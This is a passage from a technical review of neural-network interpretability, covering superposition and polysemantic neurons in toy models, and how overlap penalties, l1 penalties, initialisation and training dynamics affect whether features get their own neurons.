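The measures disagree most about units that look clean when strongly active and mixed when weakly active. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show an SAE latent that responds most strongly to images of polar bears and ice, but also responds more weakly to images of sports and food. They also measured class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. For one type of SAE on a supervised image classifier, mean purity was 0.15 when every active image counted equally and 0.33 when strong activations counted more. Purity is also biased against latents for broad concepts. The labels come from ImageNet, which has more than a hundred classes of dog, so a latent for dogs in general would look very impure.

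Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in neurons of Gemma 3 4B. They tested whether a unit's examples can be distinguished from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents with examples from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse with examples from the whole range. Many of these neurons would count as monosemantic if judged only on their top examples, but not if judged on the full range.

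Which range of activations matters depends on the purpose. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations and added a small trained correction to the layer's output. The modified model matched the original's predictions better than one with transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. This suggests that strong activations account for most of the layer's effect on behaviour, so mixed weak activations may do little harm to an explanation of the output. Weak activations matter more if an analyst uses a neuron as a detector and wants to infer from any activation that the feature is present.

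Detection scores can also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected units to detect each of 1500 two-word phrases. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that a neuron was almost always more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it. Yet the text that most strongly activated a neuron contained its phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder latents. The two results are compatible because each phrase is rare. If a neuron responds to a phrase that makes up one in 100,000 tokens and also to 1% of all other tokens, only about one in a thousand of its activations comes from the phrase. A high AUC shows that a unit is sensitive to a feature, but to be monosemantic the unit must also respond to nothing else.

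### Reading features from shared neurons

All these measures of individual units are based on the assumption that a feature should have its own unit. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) challenge this assumption in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They describe "feature channel coding", in which a network computes each feature on a set of several neurons, called the feature's code, and different features share some of these neurons.

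One of their trained networks has 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 hidden neurons with a ReLU and one output. Its task is to report whether both inputs are true in at least one of eight fixed pairs, such as inputs 3 and 11. Each input belongs to one pair. For that pair, six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15) have positive weights from both inputs and a negative bias, so each computes roughly

ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b)

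and becomes strongly active only if both inputs are true. The code for inputs 9 and 13 is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and the code for inputs 5 and 12 is neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15.

Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, so its activity alone does not show which pair is present. It also responds when inputs 3 and 4 are true, although they come from different pairs. But inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4, whereas inputs 3 and 11 excite all six neurons of their code. Other neurons have negative output weights and reduce the output for false matches. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights from both inputs 3 and 4, but its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel.

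Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input to the other input whose column of weights correlated most strongly with its own. They repeated this for networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. When a network had enough training data to learn its task well, the method nearly always found every pair.

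This network looks hard to interpret by the measures above. As vectors of zeros and ones, the first and third codes share three neurons and have a cosine of 3/√30, about 0.55, and most of the neurons in the three codes are polysemantic. However, each code contains a neuron that the other two lack, so the vectors are linearly independent and we can recover the values of these three features from the weighted sum of their vectors. Monosemantic neurons are therefore sufficient for reading a layer but not necessary, even for an analyst who looks only at the weights.

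The example is favourable in several ways. The inputs are already separate, labelled features, and the matching method relies on each input belonging to exactly one pair. The layer also had enough neurons to give each of the eight pairs its own, so a monosemantic solution was possible. In a related experiment with clauses of four inputs, training error began to rise once there were as many clauses as hidden neurons. The trained networks are therefore better evidence that polysemantic neurons can be readable than that heavy superposition can be. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into one part that decodes the previous layer's features and another that writes the next layer's codes, but their results on this are preliminary.

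In a language model, the analyst would first have to find which neurons make up each code. This is again the problem of estimating W, and it is harder when codes share neurons, because the analyst can no longer identify a feature from the inputs that activate a single neuron most strongly. A training method that did not aim for monosemantic neurons would therefore need another way to make the codes easy to find, such as keeping each code small and limiting how many neurons any two codes share.

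## Toy models: what the best solution looks like

In a small enough network, one can calculate which solution minimises the loss and how adding a term to the loss would change that solution. Elhage and colleagues built such a network in 2022 to study superposition, and much of the later theory uses it or a close variant.

### The model and its data

The input is the vector f of feature values itself (the paper calls it x). The network compresses it to h = Wf, which has m < d entries, and then rebuilds it with the transpose of the same matrix:

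f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here b contains one bias for each feature. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real task would suffer from an error in feature i.

Without the ReLU, a network with m neurons stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the solution depends on p, the probability that a feature is active. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two neurons and five features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the model stored only the two most important ones. At p = 0.2 it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at p = 0.1 it stored all five, as a pentagon. Models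 with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

The switch to shared dimensions is abrupt, and two features on one neuron are enough to see why. Let the importances be 1 and I ≤ 1, and leave out the biases. If the network ignores the second feature, the expected loss is Ip/3, because a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean square of ⅓. If it uses the directions 1 and −1, it makes no error unless both features are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is ⅙, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

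p < 2I/(1 + I)

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.18. If they are equally important, sharing is better for every p below 1.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best directions are nearly identical, both about 0.71, and each output is the average of the two values. If the features are equally important, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the p²/3 for opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. But no decoder can separate features that share a direction, so the arrangement with the lowest reconstruction loss can be the worst one for recovery.

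Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the paper's other results.

### The loss when one feature is active

Suppose that b = 0 and that only feature i is active, with value v. Then h = vwᵢ, and the output for feature j is v ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ), since v is positive. The output for feature i itself is v‖wᵢ‖². With equal importances, the squared error is

v² [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² ], summed over all j ≠ i

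The first term is zero when wᵢ has length 1. The sum is the interference. Only positive overlaps contribute to it, because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. If inputs with two active features are rare enough to ignore, training minimises the average of this expression over all features.

Ordinary training therefore already contains an overlap penalty, which resembles the frame potential but applies only to positive overlaps. If d ≤ 2m, the network can reduce the loss to zero by arranging the features in opposite pairs along perpendicular axes. If d > 2m, it must have some positive overlap, shorten some directions or ignore some features.

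The table applies the formula to four arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in trained models. The loss is per feature, for directions of length 1 and v = 1.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | μ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

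The opposite pair has the worst possible coherence but no loss. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the capacities clustered at these fractions, and opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Each group occupied its own subspace, at right angles to the others, so features interfered only within their group.

Unequal features distort the shapes. When five features formed a pentagon at p = 0.05, making one of them rarer let the other four move towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

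The biases also matter for the pentagon. Its neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31. If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, the network reconstructs a single active feature of value 1 exactly and sets all the other outputs to zero. A feature of value 0.5 then comes out as only 0.28, so the bias removes interference at the cost of shrinking weak features. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses the toy model by writing a typical output as a ReLU(f + ν + b), where ν is a random term for the cross-talk. For a given bias, the best scale a is then an ordinary regression coefficient:

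a = E[f ReLU(f + ν + b)] / E[ReLU(f + ν + b)²]

How much overlap can help also depends on the nonlinearity. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a version of the model with no biases, an odd power tᑫ in place of the ReLU, and feature values symmetric around zero. The best arrangement without overlap lowers the loss by order pm compared with a network that always outputs zero. If there are more than mᑫ features and p is below about 1/mᑫ, the best arrangement with overlap lowers it by order pmᑫ, as if the layer had mᑫ neurons. For q = 3 and m = 100, this requires features active on fewer than about one input in a million. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds differ, so the exact benefit is unknown.

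The construction uses directions whose overlaps are all of order 1/√m, close to the Welch bound. Cubing an overlap of 0.1 reduces it to 0.001, so weak cross-talk almost disappears. But an odd power preserves the sign, so if two features have opposite directions, activating one produces a large negative output for the other. Low coherence is therefore a sensible target in this model, whereas in the ReLU model it penalises overlaps that add no error when only one feature is active.

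### Adding an overlap penalty

To see what an overlap penalty does to the minimiser, take b = 0, equally common features and one active feature of value 1. With two features in opposite directions on one neuron, let s and t be their squared lengths. Adding λ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² for every ordered pair gives

(1 − s)² + (1 − t)² + 2λst

For λ < 1, the minimum is at s = t = 1/(1 + λ). Both features keep their directions but become shorter, so μ is still 1. For λ > 1, the minimum is at s = 1 and t = 0, or at s = 0 and t = 1, so the network drops one feature. The penalty can reduce the overlap only by weakening or removing features, because the angle between them can't be adjusted in one dimension.

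In two dimensions the angles can change, and the result depends on the number of features. With three features, every arrangement of unit vectors at least 90° apart has zero loss, including 0°, 90° and 180°. Adding a small penalty on squared overlaps makes 120° between all three the best solution, which lowers μ from 1 in that example to 0.5. This can improve recovery, because equally active features at 0° and 180° cancel, while at 120° a sparse decoder for non-negative features recovers every pair. The ordinary loss is slightly lower for the first arrangement, however. The expected loss from inputs with two active features is proportional to 0.33 there and 0.375 at 120°, because a ReLU readout cannot do what the sparse decoder does.

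A coherence penalty does harm when there are four features in two dimensions. Two perpendicular opposite pairs have zero loss, but their coherence μ is 1. The lowest possible μ is 0.71, which requires the features to lie along four lines spaced 45° apart. At least one pair of features then has a positive overlap, whichever way they point along the lines. For unit vectors, this makes the total loss at least 1, the same as if the network had ignored one of the four features.

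A penalty on positive overlaps alone avoids this problem, but it only multiplies the interference term in the loss by 1 + λ. For five features in two dimensions, a pentagon with the best lengths has a total loss of 0.80, compared with 1 for two opposite pairs and an ignored fifth feature. Once λ exceeds about 0.31, the pentagon's total, including the penalty, is higher than 1, so the penalty favours the arrangement that reduces overlap by storing fewer features.

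### Penalising the number of stored features

One could also add a penalty of λ to the loss for every feature whose direction is not zero. When only one feature is active at a time, each of the first 2m features lowers the original loss by 1, because opposite pairs do not interfere. So if λ < 1 and d ≥ 2m, the network stores at least 2m features, and if λ is large enough, it stores none. No value of λ makes it store exactly m, the most it can store without superposition.

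Storing a second feature lowers the expected loss slightly less than storing the first, because some inputs have both features active. For two equally important features on one neuron with directions of length 1, the first lowers the loss by p/3 and the second by p(1 − p)/3. A penalty per stored feature between these two values would keep exactly one feature, but at p = 0.01 they differ by only 1%. The gap is wider if the features differ in importance. In practice, the number of stored features would also need a smooth approximation, because it jumps when a direction reaches zero and gives no gradient elsewhere.

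Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause large errors. When features overlap, changing one also affects the outputs of others, which makes such attacks easier. Vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input, which would be unreasonably large for most tasks.

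### Rotations and the ℓ1 penalty

Neither the ordinary loss nor the penalties on overlap and number of features can favour monosemantic neurons. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and rotating the hidden space does not change WᵀW, so the loss stays the same on every input. If one minimiser has a separate neuron for each feature, rotating it gives equally good minimisers in which every neuron responds to many features.

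An ℓ1 penalty on the hidden vector, λ‖h‖₁, breaks this tie because rotating a vector changes the sum of its absolute values. In the plane, two perpendicular feature directions of length 1 each have an ℓ1 norm of 1 when they lie along the neuron axes and 1.41 when they are at 45° to them. All rotations have the same reconstruction loss, so even a tiny λ makes the axes the best choice.

When only one feature is active, with value 1, and d ≤ 2m, we can describe the minimisers completely. Feature i contributes at least

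(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁

and ‖wᵢ‖₁ is at least ‖wᵢ‖, with equality only when wᵢ lies along a neuron axis. Minimising over the length a = ‖wᵢ‖ then gives a lower bound for each feature. The network can reach it for all features together by putting each on its own half of an axis. The best a is slightly below 1 for small λ and jumps to zero when λ passes about 1.09.

These minimisers have at most two features per neuron, one that makes its value positive and one that makes it negative. They need not be monosemantic even when d ≤ m, because putting an opposite pair on one neuron gives a loss no higher than using two separate neurons. Which arrangement is better depends on inputs with two active features. For a pair of equally important features, sharing a neuron adds ⅓ to the average reconstruction loss on inputs where both are active, but it lowers the ℓ1 penalty by ⅔λ because their contributions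 partly cancel. Separate neurons are therefore better when λ is below about ½.

The threshold of 1.09 also helps explain why Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition with an ℓ1 penalty, though at a higher loss. For a feature with importance Iᵢ, the threshold becomes 1.09Iᵢ, so increasing λ removes the least important features first. If a direction is spread evenly over r neurons, its ℓ1 norm is √r times its length, and the threshold falls by a factor of √r. Elhage and colleagues had likewise interpreted the penalty as removing unimportant features, especially those not aligned with neurons.

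The ℓ1 penalty is much less effective at choosing a basis when superposition is heavier. If two neurons represent five features as a regular pentagon, rotating the pentagon changes the sum of the features' ℓ1 norms by only about 1%. No orientation makes the neurons monosemantic, since there are more features than neurons.

### How the network divides its capacity

Scherlis and colleagues explain which features share dimensions by treating capacity as a limited resource divided among features. If more capacity never increases the loss, the best solution uses all the available capacity, m. At the optimum, all partly represented features have the same marginal return, which is the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal return is still above this shared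 level at capacity 1, and no capacity if its return is below that level even at capacity 0.

Features share dimensions in the best solution only if giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase instead, each addition of capacity to a feature makes the next addition more valuable, so in the best solution some features get a full dimension and others get none.

They solve this exactly for a network that computes y = Σ vᵢfᵢ², using fewer squaring neurons than features. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ measures importance. With the best bias, the expected loss is

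(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j and κ is the average of fᵢ⁴. This average grows as features become rarer. If active values are spread evenly around zero, κ = 1.8/p. Errors in a feature's own contribution then outweigh the cost of overlap, and sharing becomes worthwhile.

In the best solution, a feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ > c, none if vᵢ < 2c/(κ − 1), and a fraction of one if vᵢ is in between. The constant c is chosen so that the capacities add up to m. If κ ≤ 3, which means p ≥ 0.6 for these values, no feature has to share a dimension. With six features on three neurons, five of them with importance 1, and p = 0.1 (so κ = 18), the sixth feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above about 2.1 and none if it is below about 0.18.

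Adding an overlap penalty λ Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to this model's loss changes the factor 2 in front of the second sum to 2 + λ. Dividing the new loss by (2 + λ)/2 gives the original loss with a smaller κ, so the penalty has the same effect on the minimiser as making the features less sparse. When λ reaches κ − 3, returns stop diminishing and the network can do no better than store the m most important features separately. In the example with six equally important features, this happens at λ = 15, and the task loss rises from about 11 to 51.

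Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in Elhage and colleagues' ReLU model, where important features each have their own dimension, unimportant ones have none, and sparse features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Capacities in the ReLU model often stay close to ½ over a wide range of importance and sparsity, because two features can share a dimension so effectively by pointing in opposite directions. In the squaring model, capacities change smoothly with importance and sparsity, and all the partly represented features share one large subspace.

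### Why this is easy only in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons too, but they were much less confident that the geometric shapes would appear. The calculations above depend on several simplifications, none of which holds in a language model.

The toy model's input is a list of known features, so every entry of WᵀW describes a known pair. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the earlier example of the cities shows the danger of using the wrong one. The importance and frequency of each feature are also unknown. Elhage and colleagues left open how to estimate them, and without them we cannot predict which features a penalty would remove.

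In the toy model, the feature directions are given by the parameter W. In a language model, even with an agreed list of features, researchers would have to estimate the directions and update the estimate as training changes them. A penalty computed from an SAE could then fall because the SAE no longer captured some features, even though the true directions overlapped as much as before.

The basic model has independent features, but Elhage and colleagues also tested pairs of features that are always active together. The network put the two features at right angles when it had room, placed them side by side when it had less, and stored only their sum when it had less still. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues used real word statistics in an autoencoder with 800 hidden dimensions. At an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover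 522 frequent words, while another 4073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. A penalty suited to one group might not help recover the other, or might make it harder to recover.

Correlations also affect which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the cosines between class directions in models trained from ten random seeds. The average correlation between two models' cosines was about 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs, and between 0.80 and 0.92 with inputs correlated across all classes. Independent, equally important features are interchangeable, so the loss doesn't depend on which of them share a dimension. In a language model, the overlaps are more likely to reflect the data, so penalising them is riskier.

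The hidden layer in the basic toy model only stores features. When a hidden layer also computes something, a ReLU usually acts on each of its neurons, so rotating the layer changes the function. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 such neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. All the neurons were monosemantic when the features were always active, and all were highly polysemantic at p = 0.001. At intermediate values of p, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones, which would make them look monosemantic when strongly active and mixed when weakly active. The ordinary loss can therefore favour monosemantic neurons in some layers of a language model, though not in the basic toy model. Shi and colleagues also report that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task needs a wider layer than one that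 only stores the answers. A layer wide enough for its features to be recovered may therefore be too narrow for the computation the network has to do.

Finally, toy models are trained to reconstruct their input, so interference always counts as an error and losing a feature directly raises the loss. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so overlap raises its loss only if it worsens a prediction, and a feature that does not help to predict text does not lower the loss. Removing a rare feature may also have almost no effect on the average loss. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens and improves the prediction by 5 nats (the unit of the cross-entropy loss) when it does, dropping it raises the average loss by only 0.000005. An added penalty could remove thousands of such features before the average loss changed much.

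## What gradient descent reaches

Gradient descent starts from random weights and lowers the loss in small steps, so it may not find the weights with the lowest loss. It can get stuck at a spurious local minimum, or training can end too early. If several solutions have equally low loss, the one it finds depends on the starting weights, and some solutions can be easier to interpret than others.

### Easy and hard overlap penalties

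The frame potential is easy to minimise because it has no spurious local minima, as Benedetto and Fickus proved. Minimising μ is the packing problem of arranging d lines through the origin so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Mixon and colleagues note that similar problems with points on a sphere appear to have exponentially many spurious local minima.

A small example shows why the frame potential does not trap gradient descent. Let two directions in the plane coincide, w₁ = w₂ = (1, 0), and let w₃ = (0, 1). The frame potential is 5, and no small rotation changes it to first order. But if w₁ and w₂ turn away from each other, each by an angle t, it becomes

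5 − 4 sin²t + 8 sin⁴t

The frame potential starts to fall as soon as t increases from zero, and it reaches its minimum, 4.5, at t = 30°. Mixon and colleagues prove the general case. At any critical point above the minimum, some subspace contains more directions than it has dimensions, and rotating those directions out of the subspace lowers the frame potential.

The starting point still matters a little, since two directions that start out identical receive the same gradient and never separate. Mixon and colleagues show that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, ends at a tight frame if every set of m initial directions is linearly independent. Random directions satisfy this condition with probability 1.

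Reaching a tight frame does less for recovery than one might hope. The gradient of the frame potential is 4WWᵀW, so a step of size η replaces W with

(I − 4ηWWᵀ)W

and then rescales the columns to length 1. For small η the matrix in brackets is invertible, so the step only stretches the hidden space. A frame-potential penalty on its own can therefore affect ℓ1-recoverability only by changing the units of the features. In a random layer with 256 neurons and 1024 features, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie between about 1 and 9, and the penalty would bring them all to 4. By a rough estimate, μ would fall only from 0.30 to 0.26. At least the result is better than the worst minimiser, four copies of 256 perpendicular directions, because an invertible stretch cannot make different directions coincide.

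For complex vectors, Mixon and colleagues extend the theorem to every convex function of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. None of these functions can detect duplicated directions either. *Fusion Frame Homotopy and Tightening Fusion Frames by Gradient Descent* (2022) gives conditions under which a similar result holds for subspaces rather than single directions, which might suit features that need several dimensions.

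A penalty's designer therefore has to choose between a quantity that gradient descent reliably minimises and one that controls the worst pair. The sum of |wᵢ · wⱼ|ᵖ moves from the first to the second as p grows, but the theorem covers only p = 2 and only the penalty by itself. Adding a task loss can create spurious local minima even if neither the penalty nor the task loss has any.

The toy model has such minima already, without any added penalty. Take two features and one neuron, with no biases and one feature active at a time, with value 1. If the two weights w₁ and w₂ have the same sign, the loss is

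1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)²

If the two weights start with the same sign, gradient descent multiplies both by the same factor at each step and stops when w₁² + w₂² = 1, where the loss is 1. If they start with opposite signs, it reaches a loss of 0. A random start leads to the higher loss half the time. In that case, the feature with the larger weight always gets the larger output, even when only the other feature is active. With a second neuron, gradient descent could avoid this by turning the two feature directions away from each other, but an ℓ1 penalty can prevent that by holding the features to the neuron axes.

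### How features come to share a neuron by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyzes the mechanism in a version of the toy model without biases. The layer has at least as many neurons as features, and each training input has a single active feature with value 1. The initial weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of order 1/√m, so the length of each direction does not depend on the width m. The loss includes an ℓ1 penalty λ‖h‖₁ on the hidden vector.

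Under gradient descent, direction i changes at the rate

4(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) wᵢ − 4 Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ), summed over all j ≠ i

The first term moves the length of wᵢ towards 1. The sum pushes wᵢ away from directions it overlaps positively with. The last term shrinks every nonzero weight at the same speed, whatever its size.

Early in training the overlaps are small, so we can ignore the sum. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks them all equally. A weight therefore grows if its absolute value is above

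λ / (4(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²))

and shrinks if it is below. With λ = 0.04 and ‖wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.12 grows while one of 0.08 shrinks. As small weights disappear, the ℓ1 norm of the direction falls and its length moves closer to 1. This raises the threshold, which then eliminates larger weights too, until only one remains. The whole process takes a time of order 1/λ. Usually the surviving weight is the one that was largest at the start, so random initialisation largely decides which neuron a feature gets.

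Two features collide if their largest initial weights belong to the same neuron. By symmetry this has probability 1/m for each pair. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

d(d − 1)/(2m)

For d = m = 256 this is 127.5. Three features on one neuron count as three pairs.

Training undoes about half of these collisions. If the two weights have the same sign, the overlap is positive and the sum in the equation shrinks both of them. One or both soon drop to zero, and a feature that loses its weight has to be represented by another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so training leaves both features on the same neuron. Opposite signs occur half the time, so the corrected estimate is d(d − 1)/(4m), or about 64 polysemantic neurons for d = m = 256.

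The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the total number of neurons, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. Even with 4096 neurons, or sixteen per feature, the formula gives about four polysemantic neurons. Widening the layer is an impractical remedy, because getting that number below one would take about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and about 250 billion for a million features.

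When only one feature is active at a time, sharing a neuron does not increase the loss, so shared neurons do not mean that training failed to minimise it. A theorem about minimisers allows both shared and separate neurons, and the random initialisation determines which of them training produces. This affects interpretability because the coherence μ is 1 if any pair of features shares a neuron and 0 if none does.

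### Would features that occur together separate?

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result depends on features never being active together. If two features with opposite weights on a neuron are active at once, they cancel, which raises the loss. The commenter therefore expected polysemanticity to shrink and probably vanish if features were active independently and often enough. Lecomte agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the competition between neurons to dominate in most cases, and agreed that an experiment should measure this.

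The timing of the co-occurrence also matters. If two features have already settled on one neuron with opposite signs, moving a small weight ε to an unused neuron changes the reconstruction loss only by order ε², because that neuron affects the output through products of its own weights, which all start at zero. The ℓ1 penalty rises in proportion to λε, which is larger for small ε, so gradient descent pushes the new weight back to zero. The shared neuron is then part of a spurious local minimum, since separate neurons would give a lower loss for λ below about ½.

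Co-occurrence can therefore prevent two features from sharing a neuron only if it acts while the weights are still spread over many neurons. If features are independent and each is active with probability p, a fraction p of one feature's occurrences also contain the other. The effect is then strong for common features and weak for rare ones, so the objection is less serious for a language model's many rare features.

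Features can also end up sharing a unit because they often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives polysemantic latents from a formal model of the data and attributes them to frequent co-occurrence, even without positive correlation. An SAE has to reconstruct its input with few active latents, and using one latent for two features means one fewer active latent whenever both are present. Adding co-occurrence to the experiments of Lecomte and colleagues might therefore replace one kind of shared neuron with another.

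The commenter also asked why the ℓ1 penalty was necessary. Lecomte replied that without it the loss would not favour the neuron axes, so it is unclear what polysemanticity would mean. With the penalty, all trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1. Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so removing the penalty does not rule it out.

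*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a remedy that leaves the objective unchanged. One duplicates a neuron shared by two features, halves the outgoing weights, adds a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy and continues training, in the hope that each feature ends up in its own copy. If the noise determines the copy independently for each feature, the two features would end up in different copies only about half the time, so one might have to repeat the procedure. One also has to know which neurons to split, and as Shi and colleagues point out, a polysemantic response alone does not show whether the cause is a shortage of dimensions or the history of training.

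Insufficient training can also make features appear to be in superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was inactive on 99% of inputs, 82% of the features seemed to be in superposition after 1500 steps, but every feature had its own dimension after 8000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to learn. Someone who measured overlap only at the end of a short run would have mistaken this slow learning for a stable arrangement.

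### Choosing a solution through initialisation

If the starting point determines which solution training reaches, changing it might lead to a better solution without changing the loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this with a network that had to recover the values of 512 features from a fixed random projection into 64 dimensions. The network had a hidden layer of 1024 ReLU neurons. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so inputs had eight active features on average.

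They measured how monosemantic each neuron was by activating one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, reached the same loss, but higher rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

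The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold that blocks weak cross-talk, so Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. No neuron is active at that value, so the gradient is zero. They therefore added a small weight decay on the biases alone, which gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate and ordinary training could proceed. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the network would finish at a minimum of the original loss.

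With this start, even low learning rates led to highly monosemantic networks with about the same loss. The exact initial bias mattered little as long as it was below about −√p, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Below that level, 30 to 50% of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The method did about as well as the best ℓ1 penalty tested. An ℓ1 penalty changes which solutions have a low loss and harms task performance if it is too strong, whereas the initial bias only changes which solution training finds. However, decaying the bias too quickly gives more polysemantic neurons, and decaying it too slowly prolongs training.

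Some polysemantic neurons always remained, about as many as there were input dimensions. There were 65 with 64 input dimensions, 33 with 32 and 130 with 128. In the most monosemantic networks, these neurons mainly computed a linear adjustment to the output. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain how the most polysemantic networks worked, though they performed just as well.

The method's results also depend on the network's width, the task and the sparsity of the features. The negative start gave a slightly higher loss than the usual one with 256 to 512 neurons, and a lower loss with more than 512. When the task was to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss, but a negative start found them reliably only when combined with slower bias decay or a higher learning rate. Monosemantic neurons became rarer once more than about 16 features were active on average,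 and almost none were left at 128.

The score overstates how cleanly the neurons respond because it uses inputs with only one active feature. A threshold that blocks the cross-talk from any single feature may not block the combined cross-talk from eight. The equal loss also may not carry over to language models. In Bricken and colleagues' later example, a polysemantic neuron achieves a lower cross-entropy than a monosemantic one. When the solutions differ in loss, a good starting point may not keep training at the interpretable one.

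### Plateaus and missed transitions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the solutions that training passes through with those that fit the data best. It studies the toy model with six features, two hidden dimensions and one active feature per input. Regular polygons with four, five or six feature directions are critical points of the model's loss. In the pentagon, the network ignores the sixth feature.

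They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights given n training samples. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that they used, predicts that Bayesian learning favours the region of weights with the smallest value of

nL + c log n

up to a constant for each region. Here L is the loss and c measures complexity, which is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without changing the loss. The pentagon has L = 0.069 and c = 7, and the hexagon has L = 0.048 and c = 8.5. The pentagon is simpler because the ignored feature's two weights and its bias can vary freely. With few samples the difference in complexity matters more, and with many samples the difference in loss does. The theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600,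 and sampling from the Bayesian distribution showed one between 600 and 700.

SGD passed through the same kinds of polygon. Its loss plateaued near the critical points and then dropped suddenly, for example when the directions changed from a square to a pentagon. But Chen and colleagues did not see a change from pentagon to hexagon, although they trained on 1000 samples, more than the switch requires. A run that stays at the pentagon has a loss 43% higher than the hexagon's. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two arrangements, or that SGD rarely makes the change.

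The formulas suggest one reason why a run can miss the better solution, the hexagon. In the basic pentagon, the sixth feature has a negative output bias and a direction that is short or zero, so the ReLU keeps its output at zero and no gradient reaches its weights. Jermyn and colleagues needed bias decay to avoid the same problem. Coherence could be a misleading measure here, because the pentagon's five stored directions have μ = 0.81, while the hexagon contains opposite pairs and has μ = 1. The pentagon would score better only because it lost a feature.

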